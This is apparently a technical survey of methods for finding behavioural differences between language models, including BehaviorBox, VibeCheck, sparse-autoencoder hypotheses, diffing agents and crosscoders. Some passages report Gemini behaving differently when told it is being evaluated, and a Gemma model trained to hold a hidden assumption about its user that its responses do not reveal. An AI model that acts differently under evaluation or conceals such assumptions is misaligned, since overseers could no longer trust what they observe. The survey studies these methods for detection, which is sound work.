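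Some of the differences between model families may come from the way BehaviorBox calculates word probabilities. In most models, a space belongs to the start of the next token, so a word's probability does not include the chance that the word ends there. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example "I was a mat in". If a model gives "matron" a high probability, the low chance of the word ending at "mat" reduces the probability of "in" instead of "mat". They expect the largest errors next to places where a model predicts punctuation, and many BehaviorBox features are about punctuation and spacing.

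Models in the same family usually split text in the same way, so the error should affect them similarly. It could create a false gap between models from different families. Tjuatja and Neubig warn that combining tokens into words may add noise when models split text differently. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) gives a correction that a future version could use.

### A test on text the models wrote

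A model that gives a word a high probability in someone else's text may not use that word more often in its own. Tjuatja and Neubig tested this with Llama 13B and OLMo 13B. They picked eight strings from the feature lists, four favoured by each model, and predicted that the model that gave a string a higher probability would also write it more often. They then sampled 500 texts of 400 to 600 words from each model, without a prompt, and counted each string. They compared the counts with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all 1,000 texts by how often the string appears and checks whether one model's texts tend to rank higher.

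| String | Model predicted to write it more | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tab | Llama | 0.000048 |
| Quotation mark | Llama | 0.02 |
| "https" | Llama | 0.0000085 |
| "morrow" | Llama | No occurrences |
| Full stop and quotation mark | OLMo | 0.02 |
| Two or more spaces | OLMo | 0.03 |
| HTML code for "less than" | OLMo | 0.16 |
| Comma | OLMo | 0.00073 |

Six of the eight predictions were significant at the 0.05 level, without a correction for the number of tests. For "morrow", part of the old spelling "to-morrow", a search of 5,000 texts found 20 occurrences from Llama and none from OLMo. Several of the 20 could come from a single imitation of a Victorian novel, so they are weaker evidence than occurrences in 20 separate texts would be.

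This is the paper's best evidence, because the search had not used any of these texts and the strings can be counted without using the models' probabilities. It is also narrow, because Tjuatja and Neubig chose strings that were easy to count, and counting quotation marks cannot test a feature that concerns only those at the start of questions. They give p-values but not rates, so a reader cannot tell whether Llama writes slightly more tabs or ten times as many.

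The free-writing test also can't distinguish a model that is better at predicting a word from one that gives the word a high probability everywhere. BehaviorBox groups words that actually occurred, so either model can appear better at that word. Suppose A gives a comma a probability of 0.3 at every position and B gives it 0.1. A is ahead by 0.2 on every real comma. At all other positions, A has only 0.7 left for the correct word and B has 0.9, but that loss is spread over thousands of different words and may never form a feature. A would appear to be better at predicting commas and would also write too many of them, so the free-writing test would give the same result as if A had a real skill.

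### Groups built from the outcome

A more basic problem is that BehaviorBox groups words partly by the models' probabilities, then reports the gap between those same probabilities as a finding about the group. The probabilities account for 70% of the vector's magnitude, so training the autoencoder strongly favours grouping words with similar gaps.

This can mislead. Suppose two models predict commas equally well overall, but A is ahead by 0.2 on half of them and B is ahead by 0.2 on the other half, with no pattern that anyone could describe. An autoencoder that receives the probabilities can form a separate feature from each half. Each feature favours one model with perfect consistency, so both pass the filter. Claude then gets two lists of commas and will probably label them differently, although neither label would help predict which model does better on the next comma.

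The published lists contain pairs that look much like this. In the comparison of Llama 7B and OLMo 7B, one feature favours Llama on tabs followed by another tab "between segments of dialogue in narrative text", and another favours OLMo on tabs followed by another tab "and dialog or quoted speech in narrative text". Both have a consistency below 70%. The two groups may really differ, but the labels don't show how.

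The features' gaps also shrink when words that do not fit the label are removed. When Tjuatja and Neubig recalculated the medians without those words, five of the 13 features listed for the comparison of Llama 7B and 13B missed both thresholds. One of the five, about descriptions of landscapes, had a median gap of 0.003, so the gap that got it through the filter must have come largely from words unrelated to landscapes. This comparison is the worst case, since only two of the other 129 features fell below both thresholds.

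BehaviorBox also measures the gaps on the words that trained the autoencoder. Kempf and colleagues report a similar figure for their method, the share of hypotheses that a judge accepts on the data that produced them, but they treat it only as a consistency check and test generalisation on other prompts. Testing BehaviorBox on new text would not be enough, because the features a word activates would still depend on its probabilities, so the autoencoder would again select words by their outcome. A fair test has to choose the words by the label, for example by finding every "were" after "if you" in new documents, and only then look at the probabilities.

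Tjuatja and Neubig have a reasonable defence of the design, since without extra weight on the probabilities, the features might describe the text well but show nothing about the models. They also present BehaviorBox as a way to generate hypotheses for further analysis. The circularity is acceptable for that purpose, but the published gaps and consistencies are not evidence that a difference is real.

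### Repeated features and random seeds

The same passage can turn up as several features. In the comparison of OLMo 7B and 13B, four of the five features favouring the smaller model are the same note about original illustrations in HTML files, with identical medians. In the comparison of Llama 13B and OLMo 13B, four features are the same folder name in the settings of Gradle, a tool for building software. Tjuatja and Neubig attribute these repeats to large gaps on words that occur many times in nearly identical contexts.

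Counting repeated features only once can change each model's share considerably. The nine features favouring Llama 7B over its Chat version cover three subjects: notes crediting a library or the public domain, double commas in parish registers, and words for location and movement. The 17 features favouring Chat include only one obvious repeat, so Chat's share rises from 17 of 26 to about 16 of 19.

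Results also depend on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting values. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the features varied from run to run, though runs overlapped more on repetitive features and those with large gaps. They suggest that different runs find "partially disjoint, yet 'correct'" sets of features, and that users could combine several runs.

Other work on sparse autoencoders partly supports them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in one large autoencoder were shared across seeds, and that designs which keep only the most active features, as BehaviorBox does, depended more on the seed than an older design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the internal activity of GPT-2. The average feature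 reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but some reappeared in almost none. These unstable features differed individually but together covered much the same region of the data each time. This suggests that separate runs often divide the same material in different ways, which fits Tjuatja and Neubig's explanation.

However, the unstable features in that study were mostly rare surface patterns such as punctuation, formatting and word fragments. BehaviorBox returns many features of this kind. Neither study used vectors that include two models' probabilities, so the percentages may not apply to BehaviorBox. Still, a single run clearly does not produce a complete list of features.

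Keeping only the features that reappear across several runs is safer than combining all of them, which would add more repeats and chance findings. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often, and these rebuilt the data almost as well as ordinary ones. Tjuatja and Neubig also mention archetypal autoencoders, which tie features to examples in the data to make them more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) disputes this and attributes the extra stability to the runs having started from the same values.

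### Which models it can compare, and what it misses

BehaviorBox needs the probability of every word in a text that the user supplies. Anyone can calculate this for models with published weights, such as those described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and a developer can do it for its own models before an update. Outsiders usually cannot do it for commercial models. Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Claude has never returned token probabilities and that Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro, so GPT is the only one of the three families that still does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working connections to models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned token probabilities.

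Even when an interface returns probabilities, they are often for text the model writes, not text the user supplies. OpenAI's interface works this way, according to a survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), and returns up to 20 alternatives at each position. To score a supplied text, a user would have to request one token at a time, and could score a token only if it was among those 20. Scoring 80 million words would take more than 80 million requests.

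When the probabilities are available, they show how well a model predicts each next word of someone else's writing. The model is always given the correct preceding words, so its own mistakes never build up. Any probability it gives to other wordings of the same idea doesn't count in its favour. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes how a model's probability is divided among variants of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". A model that would answer correctly can therefore still give a low probability to the version in the text. Dolma was built for training language models, so a model may predict a passage well because its training data included it. OLMo 2's training data are public, so this can be checked for one of the two families.

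The method cannot show whether a response is correct, how long it is or whether the model refuses, since these are properties of whole responses. Using text that the models wrote would not necessarily broaden the findings. Kempf and colleagues tried this by running both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite over responses that one version had written. They found the positions where the models' predictions disagreed most, relative to how uncertain each model was. They then had both models write 20 short continuations from each of these positions, and a language model described the differences.

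In one mathematics response, all 20 continuations from the newer version put a formula between double dollar signs, while all 20 from the older version used single ones. In another, the newer version used headings where the older one used bold text. The disagreements were real, but nearly all were about formatting or small changes of wording. Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-level methods may be inherently poor at finding broader behavioural differences.

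## Describing how free-form responses differ

Finding differences in tone, structure or readiness to refuse requires describing each one in words and then checking how often the description fits. A language model can write the descriptions from the responses themselves or from features that a sparse autoencoder has identified.

### Proposing descriptions and checking them on more text

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out to describe how any two collections of text differ, such as last year's tweets and this year's. They showed GPT-3 five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They repeated this with different texts to get 60 candidate descriptions.

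A description based on ten texts may fit only those ten, so a second model, the verifier, checked each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. For each pair, the verifier decided which text the description fitted better. A candidate's score was roughly the share of pairs in which the verifier chose the text from the right collection, so 0.5 was no better than guessing. The system returned the five highest-scoring candidates.

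The system was tested on 54 datasets that already had a human-written description of the difference. With a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the proposer and no verifier, it came close to the human description on 4 datasets (7%). Adding the verifier raised this to 17 (31%). Training the proposer on example descriptions raised it to 33 (61%), and using a larger proposer raised it to 41 (76%). A dataset counted as a success if any of the system's five descriptions was close.

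Two collections of texts usually differ in several ways, and the most obvious difference may not be the one the user cares about. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore gave the proposer a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They built 300 test problems in which the collections differed in a way that matched the goal, such as topic, and in a more obvious way that did not, such as language. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system found the right difference in 27% of problems. This fell to 15% without the goal and to 8% without the check on more texts.

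They also applied the system to real collections, including airline reviews, political speeches and the inputs on which two models disagreed. For 21 of the discoveries, they paid crowd workers to repeat the check on held-out texts. One discovery was that reviews of one airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of another. The system estimated this gap at 0.38, on a scale where 1 means every review of one and none of the other, while the estimate from the crowd workers' answers was 0.16. In the five examples the paper discusses in detail, the system's estimate was between 1.4 and 3 times the human one. Some of the excess may come from the model's mistakes, and some from selecting descriptions with large gaps.

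### Scoring pairs of responses with VibeCheck

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, adapted this approach to two models' responses to the same prompts. They describe each difference as an axis with a low and a high end, such as "formal" to "friendly", and call it a vibe. A typical run has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both responses, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes on which the responses differ. It then merges similar axes to leave about ten.
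2. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, decide which response in each pair is higher on each axis. The score is 1 for A, −1 for B, and 0 if the responses are equal or the axis does not apply. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as 0 if it depends on the order.
3. VibeCheck removes axes on which the judges disagree too often or the models barely differ.
4. It finds the pairs for which the remaining axes do not reveal which model wrote which response, and has GPT-4o propose new axes from those pairs.

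To check whether an axis is well defined, VibeCheck measures the judges' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

VibeCheck removes an axis if its kappa is below 0.2. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, they reach 0.2 by agreeing on only 60% of pairs, so the filter removes only very vague axes.

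VibeCheck tests whether an axis separates the models by averaging the axis's scores over all prompts. If A is higher on 50 prompts out of 100, B is higher on 30 and the rest are ties, the average is 0.20. An axis passes if its average is at least 0.05 in either direction, which can easily happen by chance. Suppose the models are equal on some axis and the judges see a difference in half of 218 pairs, the number in the training half of the mathematics comparison. The axis would still pass about 30% of the time.

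VibeCheck also measures whether the axes predict which response people prefer, although it does not remove axes that fail to. It uses the scores to fit two classifiers, one that predicts the preferred response and one that predicts which model wrote which response. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy on held-out prompts, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Task | Models | First model's share of wins | Accuracy in identifying the model | Accuracy in predicting the preference |
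|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Llama 3 70B and a mix of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 80% | 61% |
| News summaries | Command X and TNLG v2 | 71% | 71% | 61% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o and Llama 405B | 76% | 97% | 73% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 99% | 89% |

In the Chatbot Arena conversations, Llama used more humour, formatting and examples than its rivals and commented less on ethics. Voters tended to prefer responses with these traits. Command X gave its summaries clear introductions and conclusions, while TNLG wrote choppy sentences. On mathematics problems that both models solved, Llama 405B put each step under a heading and explained too much. GPT-4V described the mood of a picture, while Gemini listed what was in it.

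The preference figures are weaker evidence than they look. People chose the winners only in Chatbot Arena, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose them for the other tasks. GPT-4o therefore helped to judge its own mathematics responses, and Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour their own work. Always picking the more popular model would also have been right about 71% of the time on summaries and 76% on mathematics, more often than predictions based on the axes. When one model usually wins, any trait that distinguishes it will appear to predict preferences, whether or not the judges cared about that trait. The Chatbot Arena votes were evenly split, so the 61% accuracy there is better evidence that style is related to votes. But voters may have preferred a response because it was accurate, and accurate responses may also seem more engaging.

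Dunlap and colleagues compared the differences VibeCheck found with ten common ones, such as formality and conciseness, that GPT-4o listed without seeing any responses. In the Chatbot Arena data, VibeCheck's list identified the model 80% of the time and GPT-4o's 72%, but the two lists predicted preferences equally well. The researchers also found that humour went with winning on writing prompts but with losing on science and coding prompts.

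Dunlap and colleagues checked what VibeCheck might miss by running it on responses by people and by ChatGPT that 200 annotators had already compared. VibeCheck found most of the differences the annotators had listed. It missed ChatGPT's tendency to keep strictly to the question and the possibility that ChatGPT may invent facts, which they attribute to the weaknesses of GPT-4o as a proposer. Three of VibeCheck's ten axes were variations on the finding that ChatGPT's responses were longer and more detailed. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs can return different axes.

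Report Cards, a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues, also uses a language model to describe models' characteristics, but as a summary. A summary may be easier to read than a set of scores, though someone must turn each claim into a hypothesis before a judge can test it.

### Finding differences with a reader model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues use a different source of candidates. They pass both models' responses through a third model, the reader, and record which features of a sparse autoencoder become active. The autoencoder works on the reader's internal activity at each token, so it can pick up properties of individual words as well as of longer passages. The procedure is as follows:

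1. Llama 3.3 70B reads each response, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features shows which features are active at each token.
2. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on at least one token.
3. For each feature, the method subtracts the share of B's responses that contain it from the share of A's. It keeps up to 200 features with the largest gaps, provided the gap is more than 3 percentage points.
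4. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads ten texts in which a feature is active and ten in which it is not, and writes a label for it.
5. Gemini combines the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and an LLM judge checks each one on every response.

The method needs only the text of the responses, so it works on commercial models whose internal activity is private. The reader has to process each response only once, even if the user later compares the model that wrote it with several others.

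Jiang and colleagues compared each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. For each behaviour, they measured the gap to the other model that showed it most often. Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, and asked for more context 46 points more often than the next highest model. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases such as "Of course!" 51 points more often than a Qwen3 model.

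They also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself on 2,000 programming tasks, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request). With a system prompt saying that it was being evaluated, the model stated the aim of the problem 23 points more often. With one saying that it was deployed in production, it planned and gave step-by-step explanations 17 to 18 points more often. Since both prompts changed the responses, the cause may be having any system prompt at all, rather than being told about an evaluation. A comparison with a neutral system prompt could test this.

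Jiang and colleagues also used the method to look for behaviour that appears only with certain prompts. They searched for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occurred together more often in each new generation of OpenAI models. One pair suggested that newer models were more likely to give objects human qualities during role-play. The researchers checked this with 185 newly generated role-play prompts. The trend held, and GPT-5 gave objects human qualities almost every time.

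For comparison, they built two versions of the language-model approach based on work by Dunlap and colleagues. In both, a language model described how the responses to each prompt differed. One version then summarised these descriptions and the other clustered them. On average, the autoencoder's hypotheses had larger gaps. The judge also confirmed more of them when one model was compared with many. With only two sets of responses, the confirmation rates were similar, and the autoencoder's hypotheses covered about the same share of responses or slightly fewer.

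| Comparison | Sparse autoencoder | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million tokens | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna 7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without system prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is seven- to eightfold when many comparisons reuse the same responses, but only about twofold in the other two cases. Token counts are also an imperfect guide to cost, because Llama processes most of the autoencoder's tokens, while Gemini processes all or most of the other methods' tokens. The service that Jiang and colleagues used accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text, so they analysed only texts shorter than that.

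### Two descriptions of the same tables

The two approaches can describe the same difference in quite different terms. Kempf and colleagues applied revised forms of both to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the newer of which used many more tables. The language-model approach produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder approach detected more Markdown table syntax, "specifically the pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". In Markdown, a way of formatting plain text, vertical bars separate a table's columns and a row of hyphens marks off the heading.

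Suppose someone asks both versions to compare three laptops, and the older one replies in paragraphs while the newer one uses a table. A language model that reads both responses will probably write that the newer one lists the specifications in a table. For a meal plan request, it might write that the newer version arranges the week as a grid. Clustering groups these descriptions together, and the summary keeps only what they share, which is that the newer version uses tables to organise information.

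The reader model processes the same laptop table one token at a time. One feature may be active on the vertical bars and another on the row of hyphens. Both become candidates because both are active in far more of the newer version's responses. The language model that labels them receives example texts with the active tokens marked and an instruction to be as specific as possible. The marked tokens are bars and hyphens, so the labels are likely to describe those characters.

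The later steps also affect how abstract the descriptions are. When Jiang and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-120B, their autoencoder hypothesis described a Markdown table with vertical bars and column headings, used for comparisons. The hypothesis covers both the characters and their purpose, probably because Gemini combined several features into one sentence. In a wider comparison, however, Kempf and colleagues found that the language-model approach consistently gave more abstract descriptions.

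The wording of a hypothesis affects what a later check will count. A program can search for vertical bars, but it will also find them in code and will miss tables written in HTML. An LLM judge can recognise a table in any format, but if the hypothesis emphasises "organized and structured information", it may also accept a bulleted list. The wording "Presents information in a table" would mostly avoid both problems.

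### Vague, bundled and misleading descriptions

Some descriptions are too vague to be proved wrong. One hypothesis from Jiang and colleagues' clustering method was that LLaVA-NeXT's responses were either more complete and explanatory or significantly less helpful and more incomplete. Almost any difference in quality fits one half or the other. The judge still found it 1.5 points more often in LLaVA-NeXT's responses than in Vicuna's, which passed their minimum of 1 point. VibeCheck's instructions give "Content Quality" as an example of a bad axis because it does not explain what high quality means.

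Other descriptions combine several differences. In the 2022 system, GPT-3 tended to write sentences such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which the verifier could not check as a single claim. Zhong and colleagues prevented this by blocking the word "group" and ending each description at the first comma or full stop. Later methods rely on instructions to keep to one concept, which work less well. Jiang and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-120B show how much this can affect the measured gap:

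| Hypothesis about GPT-OSS-120B | Method | Gap to a Qwen3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Markdown tables with vertical bars and column headings | Sparse autoencoder | 38.1 points |
| Uses tables to organise and compare information | Language model, clustering | 34.6 points |
| Uses tables, numbered sections and clear headings | Language model, summarising | 7.7 points |

All three hypotheses mention tables, but the last also mentions numbered sections and headings, which other models use too. The judge may have accepted many of the other models' responses because of the headings alone, hiding most of the difference in table use. Splitting such a hypothesis into separate sentences before the check would avoid this.

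A label can also misinterpret a real pattern. Jiang and colleagues report that LLaVA-NeXT differs most from Vicuna in appealing more to common knowledge or consensus, by 15.9 points. Elsewhere they describe nonsensical uses of words like "everybody" and "nobody", such as a refusal followed by "nobody likes a dirty talker". The two descriptions may well refer to the same pattern. Someone who read only the first would think the model had changed its style of argument, when it may just have been inserting stray words. Reading a few of the responses would probably reveal the mistake.

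Searches also return many accurate but trivial findings about formatting. With the evaluation prompt, Gemini used "The" to introduce a problem 19 points more often and put certain punctuation marks at the end of sentences or blocks of code 16 points more often. GPT-OSS-120B's second-largest difference was garbled characters, which could be an artifact of storing or processing the text. Such findings can still be useful clues. The extra uses of "The" probably come from phrases such as "The problem asks us to", which reflect the more formal explanations that other hypotheses describe directly.

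Differences in response length can make models seem to differ in other ways when they don't. The autoencoder method counts a feature as present if it is active anywhere in a response, so a longer response has more chances to contain it. Kempf and colleagues found that responses averaged 68 tokens for their modified model and 496 for the original. If both models triggered a feature at random once per 1,000 tokens, it would appear in about 7% of 68-token responses and 39% of 496-token responses. The method would show a gap of 32 points even though both models use the feature at the same rate. Counting activations per 1,000 tokens, or comparing only responses of similar length, would largely remove this effect.

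The topic of the prompts can cause similar confusion. Even when both models receive the same prompts, a hypothesis may apply only to the topics in the prompt set. Jiang and colleagues tested the evaluation prompt only on programming tasks, so their results do not show that this prompt makes Gemini more structured in ordinary conversation. A description can also present the topic as the behaviour. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the autoencoder approach produced a description of the model promoting "aggressive, high-impact, or rapid growth strategies". The language-model approach produced a description of unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, which would alert a reader to check topics other than finance.

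An accurate description can still be too narrow. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's. They point out that women might mention people of all kinds more often, which would produce the same result. Similarly, if a search finds that model A mentions doctors more often than model B, testing related hypotheses about lawyers, teachers and friends would help show how broad the difference is.

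The autoencoder method of Jiang and colleagues can also lose context, because the reader receives only the responses. Kempf and colleagues note that "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. Their 2026 version gives the reader the prompt as well, but counts only the features that are active in the response. Their language-model version keeps a cluster only if at least 65% of its descriptions attribute the behaviour to the same model.

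None of these methods describes how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary, because they collect one response per prompt from each model and test hypotheses about individual responses. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026) judged variety mainly by reading outputs, from a handful to hundreds, because text has no agreed unit of variation. One participant had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet, and wondered whether stories with different plots were still similar if the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido. A single story would not reveal the repeated names, so finding this kind of difference would require many responses to the same prompt and hypotheses about the whole set.

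## Finding differences that a fixed prompt set misses

Analysing a model's responses cannot reveal a behaviour that none of the prompts elicit. Kempf and colleagues encountered this limit with a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. Such a model might recommend a dress to anyone who asks what to wear to a wedding. Kempf and colleagues compared the modified model's responses with the original's on 1,000 WildChat prompts. Both of their search methods missed the assumption but found real side effects of the training. The modified model's responses were shorter and less detailed, and they sometimes repeated themselves or broke off.

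A later check of the responses showed that the failure occurred because the model never stated its assumption on these prompts. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to, and even on those that did, the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

### What each kind of prompt set leaves out

Adding more prompts of the same kind gives limited help in finding rare behaviours. Suppose one request in 1,000 elicits a behaviour. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none of these requests. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, but the behaviour would still appear in only 0.1% of responses. The autoencoder method of Jiang and colleagues keeps only features with a gap of more than 3 percentage points, so it would discard this behaviour at either sample size.

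Changing the mix of prompts is more effective, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that users choose prompts that suit the behaviour they care about. But someone who does this has already guessed roughly what the difference is. The usual choices each have their own gaps:

| Prompt set | Differences it is likely to show | Differences it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logged chats, such as WildChat | Format, length and tone in everyday requests | Behaviour in specialist fields or unusual situations |
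| Benchmark questions | Correctness on skills that someone already measures | Tone, advice and refusals, which these questions rarely call for |
| Persona statements, such as "I enjoy taking risks", which the model accepts or rejects | Attitudes that the model claims to have | Whether the model acts on those attitudes during a task |
| Specialist prompts, such as programming tasks | Narrow differences within the field | Anything outside the field |

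Persona statements are easy to score because the answer is yes or no, but they cover only the traits that their author thought of. Logged chats are not limited in this way, but they reflect what people asked earlier chatbots, which may differ from what people ask a new model. Combining several prompt sets fills some of these gaps, but they can all still miss a behaviour with an unforeseen trigger.

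### Agents that write their own prompts

One way round the problem is to choose the prompts during the search. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent, itself a language model, that questions two other models and decides what to ask next. A run has four stages:

1. The agent sends both models a seed prompt, such as a request for pet hedgehog names.
2. It tries prompts of its own from other fields, and can request up to five responses at a time from each model. Several responses to one prompt show how much a model varies from one attempt to the next.
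3. When it notices a pattern, it writes a hypothesis that states both the difference and the conditions under which it occurs. It then looks for prompts on which the hypothesis fails.
4. Within ten turns, it reports a hypothesis that has survived these tests or states that it found no difference.

The instructions tell the agent to take as its null hypothesis that the two models are identical, and to reject it only at the 5% significance level. They warn it about random variation, small samples and its own confirmation bias. They also tell it to look for differences that would interest a researcher and are neither too narrow nor too broad. The agent sees the models' responses but not their reasoning, and the models have no access to its earlier messages.

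Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times, each time starting from a different seed prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the seeds when asked for short, varied prompts covering the full range of what people ask AI assistants. They fall into ten groups of five, including factual questions, code, everyday advice and tests of safety limits. The seed is only a starting point, and the agent is instructed not to stay close to it.

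Four of the findings on pairs of Gemini models were:

| Models | Request | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Code that finds the *n*th Fibonacci number in about log *n* steps | Uses matrix exponentiation | Uses a method called fast doubling |
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Instructions for severe violence or making weapons | Refuses, and often adds a suicide or crisis helpline | Refuses briefly, and offers a helpline only if the request mentions self-harm |
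| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Text of an exact length, such as 37 words | Often misses the length | Meets it every time, in natural sentences |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | A short story about a brave member of some profession | Varies the hero's name and sex | Always writes a male hero, often called Elias Thorne |

A search of 1,000 logged chats would probably have missed most of these differences, because few people ask for exactly 37 words or a fast Fibonacci algorithm. Detecting the story difference also required several responses to the same prompt, which the methods described so far do not collect. In another finding, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to treat a line break in a user's Python code as a space, so it overlooked an indentation error that Gemini 3 Flash caught. This looks like a fault that a developer could fix.

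These examples do not show what a typical finding is like, because Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting for each pair of models from the nearly 50 findings that the 50 runs produced. Google DeepMind says the findings held up to spot checks, but gives no rates or sample sizes. A behaviour said to occur "every time" may therefore have been tested only a few dozen times.

Five responses per model can establish only a very large difference on a single prompt. If all five of A's responses show a behaviour and none of B's do, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.008. If four of A's responses and one of B's show it, the p-value is 0.21. These values assume a single planned test, whereas the agent chooses each test after seeing earlier results. The agent is therefore best at finding behaviours that one model almost always shows under some condition. It could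 easily overlook a behaviour that rises from 10% to 30% of responses, unless it pooled results from many prompts.

The agent's prompts are also not a sample of what users ask, so its findings don't show how often a difference affects users' conversations. A difference such as "refuses and adds a helpline" could affect one conversation in a thousand or one in a million. And since each run reports only one difference, the agent can report an obvious difference and leave out a subtle one. For instance, it reported the modified Gemma model's short, plain responses but missed the model's assumption about gender. Giving later runs a list of earlier findings to ignore might reduce this problem.

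### How a crosscoder compares internal activity

A model's internal activity may reflect an assumption about the user that its response never mentions. Kempf and colleagues think that access to this activity could plausibly have exposed the assumption about gender. The usual tool for such a comparison is the crosscoder, which works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and researchers record each model's activity at one layer, usually near the middle, for every token.
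2. An encoder turns the two records into a single list of features, of which only a few are active at once.
3. Two decoders, one for each model, try to rebuild the original activity from that shared list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to reduce the rebuilding errors for both models.

If *f* is the strength of a feature on a given token, the two decoders compute:

A's activity ≈ Σ *f* × (the feature's direction in A)

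B's activity ≈ Σ *f* × (the feature's direction in B)

The strengths are the same in both lines, but each feature has two directions, and the length of a direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model. Researchers compare the two lengths with a simple ratio:

relative length = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A feature with length 3 in both models has a relative length of 0.5 and counts as shared, while one with length 3 in model A and 0 in model B has a relative length of 1 and counts as specific to A. *AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025) compares individual neurons instead of learned features, for models with the same architecture.

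A crosscoder search only requires the models to process existing text, so it can cover far more text than a comparison of responses. The results still depend on the choice of text, because the crosscoder can't learn a feature that the text never activates.

### Shared features that look model-specific

The first crosscoders often labelled a feature as belonging to one model when both models had it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the L1 penalty, the term that keeps most features inactive during training. For each feature, the penalty is:

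penalty = λ × *f* × (length in A + length in B)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to reconstruction error. The penalty can cause two kinds of mistake. The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a feature is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose the feature's true contribution has length 2 in a chat model and 0.4 in the base model it was made from, and that *f* and λ are both 1. For each model, training then minimises (true length − learned length)² + learned length. The best learned length is the true length minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. This gives 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the feature appears to be absent from the base model even though it is present there at a fifth of its strength in the chat model.

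The second mistake is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for each model. The penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for one feature with lengths 2 and 2 as for two features, one with lengths 2 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 2. A concept such as refusing a request could then appear twice, once as specific to the chat model and once as specific to the base model.

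Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to detect both mistakes. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model, finds the multiple of it that best rebuilds the base model's activity, and divides that by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A result near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example above, the result would be about 0.2. They apply the test to the activity that the crosscoder rebuilt, which reveals decoupled features, and separately to the activity it failed to rebuild, which reveals shrunken ones.

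In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the L1 penalty marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink a direction, and a duplicate feature now takes up one of the limited places. Most of the features that the new crosscoder marked as chat-specific passed the test. They included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own feelings and several for different reasons to refuse.

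They also tested whether these features affect what the model writes. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the unaltered chat model. From the BatchTopK crosscoder, they used the 3,176 features whose lengths were most chat-specific. Near the start of a response, the top half of these closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty, ranking features by length did not identify the important ones.

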